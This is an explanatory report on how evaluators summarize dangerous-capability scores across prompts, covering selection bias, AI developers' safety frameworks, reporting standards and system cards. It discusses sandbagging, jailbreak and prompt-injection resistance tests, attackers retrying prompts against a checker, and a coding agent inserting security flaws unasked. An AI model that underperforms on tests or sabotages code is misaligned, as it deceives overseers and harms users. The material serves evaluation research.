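But some prompts are better than others on most items, and the simple shuffle removes this difference too. Cakiroglu and colleagues also ran a version of the shuffle that kept each copy's total number of successes. This version suits prompts better because it tests only whether different prompts work on different items. In the geometry experiment, it gave a similar result (p = 0.063).

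### Separate data for selection and scoring

Testers can avoid most of the inflation by choosing prompts with one set of results and scoring them with another. They can split either the attempts or the items, and the two splits measure different things.

Evaluators can split the attempts on each item, using half to choose its prompt and the other half to score that prompt. In the example with ten equally good prompts, this gives the correct average of 40%. If the prompts differ, the result tends to be slightly below the true oracle score, because evaluators will sometimes choose the wrong prompt when they use only half of the attempts.

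*VidRouteBench* (2026) applies this kind of split to video generators. Choosing and scoring the best configuration for each request on the same random seed gave a gap of 0.426 on the benchmark's scale. Scoring those choices on a different seed reduced the gap to 0.199, or 47% of its original size.

Splitting the attempts on each test item does not give a deployable score, because testers still use the item's answer to choose its prompt. They have to split the items instead, choosing a prompt on one set and retesting it on another. The same split works for a rule that picks a prompt for each item, if they train the rule on the development items and finalize it before the test.

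Shihab and colleagues correct for the selection bias that arises when testers report the best of several rules. They do this by calculating confidence intervals that hold for all the rules at once. They tried eleven rules for choosing among eight small open-weight models. On all four main benchmarks, the interval for the best rule's gain over the best single model had a lower bound of zero.

### The share of the gap that selectors recover

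Researchers often report how much of the possible gain a selector achieves:

share recovered = (deployable score − reference score) / (oracle score − reference score)

The percentage of the gap that a rule recovers depends heavily on the reference. A rule that scored 70% on the ten-item test would recover 33% of the gap above the best single prompt, 43% above the mean, and 50% above prompt A. Chen points out that the percentage is undefined until the reference is named. It can also be negative, for example if a rule scores 50% and the reference is prompt B.

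The strongest routers that Shihab and colleagues tested closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. On HellaSwag, for example, the best single model scored 65.7%, the oracle scored 93.7%, and the best router improved on the single model by 2.6 points.

Part of that gap was probably unrecoverable. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and if eight models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be correct 90% of the time. The oracle's score includes these correct guesses, but a router cannot predict which model will guess correctly.

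Oracle scores can also mislead when testers use them to compare systems. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (Zhang, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examines programs that first choose a family of algorithms and then one algorithm within it. Researchers sometimes score only the first step and assume a perfect choice in the second. When Zhang et al. replaced the perfect choice with a real selector, the apparent winner changed in four of ten comparisons. A developer would make the same mistake by comparing the best prompts from two families when nobody could have identified either prompt in advance.

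### The early warning from few-shot learning

The difference between hindsight and deployable selection became a concern for prompts in 2021. Researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which they called few-shot learning. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many of these researchers had used many additional answered examples to choose their prompts. People who had only a handful of examples therefore could not get the reported scores.

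Perez and his co-authors tested how well someone could choose a prompt using only a few examples. They gave nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, five examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind, they chose one of about 12 prompts by cross-validation. This method hides one example at a time and measures how well the model predicts it from the others when given each prompt.

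The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt in hindsight, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best. For most models, they beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Selection also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13% relative to the average prompt. Selecting a prompt without hindsight can therefore do worse than choosing one at random, particularly with as few as five examples.

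Selection can work better when it uses many items, even without their correct answers. Yang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of 13 data sets and chose among them using only the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. The best existing rule achieved 87.8% of the score of the best prompt in hindsight, and the researchers' improved rule achieved 95.0%. Two other existing rules, one of which selects the prompts to which the model assigns the highest probability, did no better on average than the average prompt.

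### Prompt optimization on HELM

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much automatic prompt optimization raises benchmark scores. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework.

One study compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives. One put the same instruction in a new template, and another also asked the model to reason step by step. The other two came from optimizers, programs that search for a better prompt. The first optimizer chose worked examples, and the second also rewrote the instructions. Both optimizers used only training questions, so their results are deployable scores.

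| Prompting method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% |
| Same instruction, new template | 61.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| The two optimizers, averaged | 66.3% |
| Best method for each model, in hindsight | 66.6% |

The study's main figure, an average gain of about 6 points, comes from the last row. Choosing prompts in hindsight contributed little to it, since asking every model to reason step by step would have gained 5.7 points. The optimizers added almost nothing beyond that. Most of the gain therefore came from step-by-step reasoning, a fixed factor that testers can set without a search.

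The models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult reasoning questions, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude led 80.6% to 78.4%.

In one case on the same benchmark, the second optimizer's prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 64.7% to 56.5%, below the model's average of 64.2% over the five methods. The optimizer had only 35 questions to learn from and 35 to compare candidate prompts on, fewer than the 200 it normally needs. A tester who relied on that prompt would have underestimated the model.

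### Items that no tested prompt solves

Models get some benchmark questions wrong under every prompt that testers try, as with item 10 in the example. To look for such questions, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, created more than 6,500 versions of each of 7,800 multiple-choice questions. They varied the instructions, the number of worked examples, and the labels, order and separators of the answer options. Running these versions on small open-weight models produced more than 250 million outputs.

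Each model answered some questions incorrectly under every tested version of the prompt. Habba and colleagues suggest treating these questions as inherently hard for the model. Failing every version is stronger evidence of a missing ability than failing one, because choosing a different tested prompt would not have helped. But the versions differed mostly in wording and layout, so the model might still succeed with step-by-step reasoning, a tool or further training.

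A success under one of 6,500 versions is very weak evidence of ability. A model that always picked the first option would be right whenever the correct answer came first, and one of the tested orders deliberately put it there. That order can be scored but not deployed, because nobody could arrange the options that way without knowing the answer.

Habba and colleagues also used the data to compare ways of finding a good prompt on a limited budget. Taking the prompt with the best observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. Choosing the best wording, labels and separator independently of one another worked better, because each sample then provided information about many prompts.

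### When an actor can check the answer

All the selectors so far choose a prompt without knowing whether it will work. If an actor can check each answer reliably and with little effort, trying the prompts in turn until one works is also a deployable method. In the ten-item example, the actor runs prompt B on every item, then runs prompt A on the four that B failed (items 1, 2, 3 and 10). This solves nine items, so the deployable score equals the oracle's 90%, and it takes 14 calls, 1.4 times as many as a single prompt.

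Checking also changes how to interpret lucky successes. The model with ten equally good prompts had a recorded oracle of 55%, which overstated what anyone could get by committing to one prompt. But an actor who can recognize success can solve 55% of the items by repeating the request until an answer works. Fowler and colleagues therefore calculate a separate oracle for selection after seeing the outputs, and state that it assumes a free judge that never makes mistakes.

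Software comes close to this ideal because an actor can run it. Hu had a model write five programs for each of about 1,000 coding problems and compared ways of choosing among them. All five came from repeated sampling, but the same calculation applies to programs from different prompts.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | 0% |
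| Tests written by the model | 75.0% | 23% |
| Judgment of a model from the same family | 75.8% | 30% |
| Tests published with the problem | 80.5% | 69% |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 100% |

Selection using the published tests never replaced a correct program with a wrong one. Selection using the model's judgment corrected 199 failures but also replaced 98 correct answers with wrong ones. Hu found that selection by a model did more harm than good on difficult science questions, where no tests could be run.

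Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, closed a larger share of the gap between one attempt and the best of several on real software repairs, using models as judges to select a repair. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the selector reached 76.4%, closing 78% of the gap. With another model, giving the selector more information about the software project raised the share from 24% to 40% for the same proposed repairs. The researchers also prove that generating more candidates does not by itself make it easier to recognize a correct one.

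An imperfect check can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose that in the ten-item example the check accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one 20% of the time. The attacker again starts with prompt B, which solves six items. On each of items 1, 2 and 3, the check has an 80% chance of rejecting B's wrong answer, in which case the attacker tries A and solves the item. The expected score is therefore 6 + 3 × 0.8 = 8.4 items, or 84%, which is much closer to the oracle score than to that of the best single prompt.

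Dangerous tasks vary greatly in how hard it is to check an answer, which limits how many attempts an actor can make. Someone writing an exploit can often run it on a private copy of the target and see within seconds whether it works. A laboratory protocol may take weeks and scarce materials to test, so an actor may be able to try only one or two of the model's answers. The oracle score over ten prompts would then greatly overstate what that actor could achieve.

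## What safety frameworks and reporting standards ask for

Attackers differ in how many answers they can check, so a rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold has to specify an actor, an amount of elicitation effort and a way of summarizing the scores. AI developers publish their rules in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares 12 of them. Most describe capability thresholds in words, and the developers compare evaluation results with those descriptions.

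OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe the actors they worry about, and the first two also describe how hard they try to elicit a model's abilities. None ties its thresholds to the mean, maximum or a quantile of performance across prompts.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

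OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, aiming for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers should also train the model further, because attackers could do the same.

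The High threshold for biology concerns a different person, a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background. The two descriptions are compatible if novices can copy prompts and scaffolds from more skilled people. But testers would need to know which person to imitate when deciding how many prompts to try and how good those prompts should be.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or expert attacks. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may decide not to investigate further.

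OpenAI does not specify which score to compare with an indicative threshold. If the threshold were 50% in the hypothetical evaluation, the mean score over prompts would be 10 points too low, while the best score from eleven prompts would reach the threshold on average. Either score could count as the result of an automated test.

OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty, but it gives no margin in points and no method for calculating one. A measured maximum can also be too high to serve as a lower bound. In the hypothetical evaluation, with only 20 items per prompt, the best measured score of ten prompts was an overestimate by almost 10 points.

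OpenAI's framework comes closest to naming a statistic in its entry on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. Testers could not get that bound from how much scores vary across prompts, because a model that held back equally under every wording would produce a low mean with a small variance, making the evaluation look precise.

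### Two rules for an uncertain score

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical capability. Requiring that a capability be ruled out is stricter than checking whether a score has crossed a threshold, and the difference matters most when a test is imprecise.

Suppose the threshold in the hypothetical evaluation applies to the mean over prompts, and testers run one prompt on 2,000 items, with a true standard error of 6.4 points. Under the first rule below, the developer restricts the model if the score reaches 50%. Under the second, it restricts the model if the upper end of a correct 95% interval reaches 50%.

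| True mean of the model | Restricted if the score reaches 50% | Restricted if 50% cannot be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% of the time | 65% of the time |
| 52% | 62% of the time | 99% of the time |

The first rule misses the more capable model more than a third of the time. The second almost never misses it, but usually restricts the 40% model, which is 10 points below the line. If the testers instead gave each of fifty prompts its own 40 items, the second rule would almost never restrict the 40% model. A developer that follows the second rule therefore has a commercial reason to test more prompts, while one that follows the first can release a model based on an imprecise test.

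OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not the statistics of capability tests.

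### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. At these levels, a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe.

The company sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level. This threshold may combine evaluation results, expert opinion and other evidence. The company does not fully assess every new version of a model, so the alert should flag a model that might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risks remain acceptable, they may move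 the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind calls the distance between the two levels a "safety buffer" and doesn't publish its size. It may test more often or adjust the alert if progress speeds up. The buffer allows for future progress, but the framework has no separate allowance for measurement error.

To elicit a model's capabilities, the company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering). It wants to assess both the model alone and the systems people will probably build with it. The critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors", but the definition of the cyber level does not describe the attacker's resources.

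Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does. For AI research, it may rely on how much its own work has sped up, which avoids having to choose prompts.

### How large a buffer would have to be

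Suppose the critical level corresponds to a mean of 50% over prompts, and later versions could gain up to 10 points before the next full assessment. An alert threshold of 40% would not reliably cover this gain, because a model with a true mean of exactly 40% will score below 40% half the time, and its successor could then reach 50% without any alert.

To limit the chance of missing such a model to 5%, the developer has to set the alert 1.645 standard errors lower, or 3.09 standard errors lower for a 0.1% chance.

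| Design | True standard error | Alert that misses 5% of the time | Alert that misses 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 2,000 items | 6.4 points | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| Ten prompts, all on the same 200 items | 3.3 points | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Fifty prompts, each on its own 40 items | 1.4 points | 37.7% | 35.7% |

With one prompt, the allowance for measurement error can equal or exceed the allowance for progress. The usual standard error, which ignores the choice of prompt, is 1.1 points for that design. A developer who relied on it would set the alert at 38.2%, expecting to miss the model 5% of the time, but would miss it 39% of the time.

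Whether a developer should accept a 5% or a 0.1% chance of missing a dangerous model depends on how much risk it is willing to take. The framework would have to specify the acceptable chance, because it can't be derived from statistics.

### Anthropic's arguments for safety

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. The first version of its policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures.

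Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated February 24, 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason was that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4 (2026), the fourth update since then, took effect on July 8.

In that version, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets them adapt their methods, but Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

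The policy describes actors more precisely than it describes tests. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns well-resourced teams that want to make new weapons, for example a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses this second threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

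These descriptions specify the actor's skill and budget, which a definition of reachable elicitation needs. They omit how long the team works on its prompts, how many attempts it makes and whether it can train the model further, so two evaluators could agree on the actor and still run very different tests.

The numbers in the policy concern research rather than test scores. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause.

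Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its policy requires them to include evaluations and their results, but does not list the number of prompts or how the error bars were calculated among the required contents. An outside reviewer might ask for both, since reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead. However, the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and withholds important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

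| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor in the first biological threshold | A novice with basic relevant training | Low to medium resourced actors | People with a basic technical background |
| Elicitation | The high end of what threat actors would do | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computing power | No set standard in the thresholds |
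| Allowance for error | Results are a lower bound; no figure | A safety buffer of unstated size | No figure |
| Summary over prompts | None named | None named | None named |

### The EU code and California's law

The frameworks began as voluntary policies but now have a legal role. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

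Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. This is harder to settle if a developer has never stated whether it will compare its threshold with the mean or the maximum, because a regulator cannot easily accuse it of using the wrong one.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for these laws. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's legal commitments therefore build on the same indicative thresholds.

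### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Under the criteria, a developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses measurable indicators of risk, sets a threshold for each, and commits to a specific safeguard if a model reaches that threshold. The thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

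Every company scored below 25% on the first step. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Without that step, nobody outside the company can judge whether an alert threshold should be at 37.7% or 35.7%. Even a company that combined the best existing practices would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes these steps. That was the lowest such score among the four areas assessed.

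Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present in the text, not how good it was. A company may test hundreds of prompts without having promised to, so the low scores do not prove that the testing was poor. The grades also predate the 2026 versions from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### STREAM's checklist

The reporting standard STREAM asks developers to publish the score that would matter to a safety assessment, and it also covers how they report results. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to write it. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though much of it would apply equally to cybersecurity.

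Three of McCaslin and colleagues' questions concern the model's performance: whether a report gives representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum; whether it gives a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs; and whether it includes results under other testing conditions. A developer could answer the last question by reporting results for a second framing or answer format, which would be a small multiverse analysis.

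To describe elicitation, a report should identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and the techniques testers used to draw out the model's abilities. If the report compares the model with people, it should also explain how testers got those people to perform well.

The checklist includes the number of items and the number of runs but has no separate question about the number of prompts. A reported "maximum" could therefore be the best of several runs of one prompt or the best of several prompts. Suppose one developer in the hypothetical evaluation runs a single average prompt five times on the same 2,000 items. The best run will typically score 40.8%, because the runs differ only by chance. A second developer runs ten prompts once each on 200 items, and the best measured score averages 50.5%. Both could report a mean of 40% and a maximum, and a reader would need a description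 of the prompts to know why the maxima are almost 10 points apart.

McCaslin and colleagues want documentation partly because developers sometimes change published tests significantly without clearly explaining how. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot compare the results with earlier ones unless they know what changed. In the invented grid of framings and formats, the same kind of change moved the score by 5 points.

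The standard also asks what evidence would prove a report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down before testing. To answer, the developer has to choose a summary score, because "We would change our conclusion if the score reached 50%" is not a usable condition until the report specifies which score. McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed.

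Some details, including prompts that work, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still describe a weak test.

### System cards

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) gives both averages and a worst case for tests of how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

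In the first test, OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models and reported the share that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This serves much the same purpose as retesting a prompt on fresh items, because it checks whether Astra learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it was trained on.

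The comparison with older models is less informative because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says lower refusal rates are to be expected for two of those models. In a reversal of the winner's curse, attacks selected for their success against one model make that model look worse than one that wasn't used to select them.

The second test measures the worst case over a stated number of tries. The attackers hold a conversation, adapt to the model's answers and get n attempts. Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots this success rate against n, so a reader can look up the result for a more or less persistent attacker. A dangerous-capability test could report its maximum over prompts in the same way.

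The two kinds of summary can make the same results look very different. In a test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, OpenAI reports that the average share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than 4 percentage points. If every attack had the same independent chance of failing, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%. Real attacks vary in strength, so these two figures are only illustrative.

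All these tests concern Astra's refusals and its resistance to manipulation. The choice of summary may have mattered less for the decision that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and no better prompt could have raised that. The remaining uncertainty was whether that success carried over to well-defended real systems.

Changes in scoring can also affect comparisons between system cards. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI compared that system with an earlier one, deep research, on questions that a language model had translated into several languages. OpenAI had made the grader stricter since testing deep research, which would have scored around 3% lower in each language under the new grader. Error bars based on repeated runs would not capture this difference. OpenAI left the old figures in the table but disclosed the difference in the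 text.

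## Mean, maximum or reachable elicitation as the test for a threshold

If a developer's framework doesn't specify how to summarize scores across prompts, the developer still has to choose a summary before comparing a model with a threshold. In the hypothetical evaluation, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on that choice. Suppose the actor the developer is worried about writes ten prompts, tests each on 20 practice questions with known answers, and keeps the highest-scoring prompt.

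| Summary | Expected success rate | Against the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | 40% | Below |
| Maximum: highest measured score of the ten prompts | 56% | Above |
| Maximum: best true score among the ten prompts | 49.7% | Just below |
| Reachable elicitation: the actor's chosen prompt on new questions | 46% | Below |

The developer would release the model if the test used the mean score and restrict it if the test used the highest measured score. Under reachable elicitation, the model would pass with a margin of 4 points.

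### The mean

When testers add prompts, they estimate the mean more precisely, but the quantity they are estimating stays the same. However, people who want to misuse a model don't pick prompts at random, so the mean may be the wrong thing to measure. The developer could lower the threshold, say from 50% to 40%, to allow for what a search for better prompts would add. This works only if a search adds the same amount for every model. Taking the best of 100 prompts adds 16 points to the hypothetical model's mean, but it would add only 5 points for a model whose scores vary by 2 points between prompts.

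Two developers can also compare their mean scores, but not their maximum scores, when one tested 20 prompts and the other 200. They need to have sampled from the same population of prompts, so both have to publish how they produced their prompts.

The mean is hard to game because developers cannot raise or lower it just by testing more prompts, but they can still lower it by including poor prompts or leaving out good ones. Under METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines, a significant fall in the score after researchers exclude or rerun some attempts is evidence of gaming. Testers can apply the same check to prompts by reporting the mean with and without those they dropped.

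The mean is the right summary when harm adds up over ordinary use. If a model gives harmful medical advice in 0.1% of conversations, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 cases, whichever wordings caused them. But when one success can do the harm, the total harm depends on whether anybody succeeds, and the few people who try hardest matter far more than the average user. The mean is then the wrong summary, even with a lower threshold, because it doesn't measure what those people can get the model to do.

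### The maximum

The case for the maximum usually starts from the fact that a missed danger may be irreversible, whereas a false alarm delays a product or hinders useful work. McCaslin and colleagues expect maximum scores to matter more in tests of dangerous capabilities, both for this reason and because a rare high score may show early what the model could do with better tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

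If one kind of error does more harm than the other, a developer has reason to act on a small probability of danger, but this doesn't determine whether the threshold should apply to mean, maximum or reachable elicitation. A developer who uses reachable elicitation can be just as cautious by restricting the model unless the evidence is clear that its score is below the threshold.

A second argument is that one high score proves the ability exists, and that other people can copy the prompt that produced it. This holds if the prompt really does raise the score, but the highest measured score is partly luck. That is why the table shows 56% for a search that typically ends with a prompt whose true score is 46%.

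McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for developers illustrates how to tell a lucky run from a better prompt. Their invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and scores 68.8% in its best run. If the runs differed only by chance and followed a bell curve, the best of ten would average about 60% and would reach 68.8% only about 4% of the time. The best run used a slightly more academic framing, which may really help the model, so a developer who saw this result should test that framing again on new items.

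The invented model scores even higher, 81.9%, when it has extra scaffolding and longer limits and only the best-scoring of five responses to each question is counted. An actor with no way to score the responses could not obtain that result.

The third argument is that attackers search for good prompts, so testers should report what a search finds. But this rule rewards developers who search less, because the maximum grows with the number of prompts tried. A developer who tried three prompts could usually release the hypothetical model, while one who tried 100 would have to restrict it.

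A regulator could remove that incentive by fixing the number of tries for everyone. It would then have to justify the number, and the natural justification is how many tries an attacker could make. The maximum over that many tries is a form of reachable elicitation.

### Reachable elicitation

Reachable elicitation matches the threat because every actor has limited skill, money and time. To use it, testers have to describe the actor precisely enough to imitate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an actor: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. For example, money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months.

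Zhang also surveyed the policies of 12 developers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. Several others use terms such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. The AI company Magic is much more specific about one cyber threat, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Testers could turn that description into a number of attempts. Zhang points out that with a vaguer one, they cannot tell whether to give the model five attempts at each task or 100.

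Even a detailed policy can leave unclear what resources it assumes actors have. Microsoft's framework matches the resources used for elicitation to those available to the relevant actors. Stelling and colleagues scored it 75% on that criterion and wanted Microsoft to state what it assumes those resources to be, such as the computing power for further training.

Any budget is a guess, but the other summaries also rest on guesses. Testers who report a mean over prompts assume that an actor tries one prompt, and those who report a maximum assume that the actor tries exactly as many as the testers did. A written budget is easier to dispute than these unstated assumptions, particularly if the developer publishes it before testing, as Zhang recommends.

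Testers can also depend less on the guess by reporting results for a range of budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for the computing power that a model uses while answering. For *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI varied the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) available for each cybersecurity task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours of a skilled person's work to roughly 14. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

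A flat curve is harder to interpret. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so more computing power probably would not help. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a curve can also be flat because the test gives the model no way to use the extra computing power.

The same kind of curve can be drawn for prompts. In the hypothetical evaluation, an actor with 20 practice questions reaches an expected 46% by trying ten prompts and 50% by trying about 110. The developer then has to decide whether the actor could write and test 110 prompts, which is a more concrete question than whether the model is "above the threshold".

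The number of actors also matters. If many people each run the ten-prompt search, the true scores of their chosen prompts will average 46% and vary by about 5.5 points. Roughly a quarter of them would choose a prompt that reaches 50%, and the best prompt among ten people would have a true score of about 54% on average. So a developer who expects many attempts at misuse should not rely on the result for a typical actor.

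A more serious objection is that techniques improve after release. METR (2024) measured how much GPT-4's performance could improve after its initial training. Further training by OpenAI raised the success rate on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's better prompts, tools and methods of choosing actions added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The tasks were moderately easy, and the models are now very old. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap for another old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

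A margin for later gains can cover some of this if the model stays on the developer's servers, where staff can retest it and add restrictions. Once the weights are published, the developer loses that option and can no longer monitor use or limit the number of attempts. The budget then has to include the best help an actor could find at any time in the future, which nobody can specify with much confidence.

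Evaluators may also be less skilled than attackers. METR aimed its guidelines at what a small, experienced team could achieve within a month, which may be too little for a popular model. METR suggests having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's score. If the second team succeeds, the first result was a poor estimate of what outsiders could reach.

### What people draw out and what inputs unlock

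*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerous a model could become if a person prompts, modifies or trains it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerously the model might behave when something in its ordinary inputs triggers it to do so.

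For example, a developer may worry that an outsider will use its model to write malicious code, or that its own coding agent will insert security flaws into the company's software without being asked. In both cases, the developer tests a substitute that is at least as dangerous as the outsider or agent it represents. A team of testers stands in for the outsider. For the coding agent, the substitute is a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

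Reachable elicitation is a suitable test when the threat is an outsider, because testers can compare their own labour and skills with the outsider's. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. The comparison holds only while the model and the methods for using it stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. Once the weights are public, the relevant comparison is with the entire machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a substitute for it.

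The coding agent faces no attacker, so testers have no attacker's budget to estimate. If harm adds up across failures, the developer needs the mean failure rate over the inputs the agent will receive in use. If a single failure would be a disaster, the developer needs the probability of at least one failure across all those inputs, with each input counting as one try. An agent that inserts a serious flaw in one of every 100,000 tasks on average will insert about ten in a million tasks, and will almost certainly insert at least one. The maximum makes sense here because the developer can forecast the number of tries from expected use.

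### Deliberate underperformance

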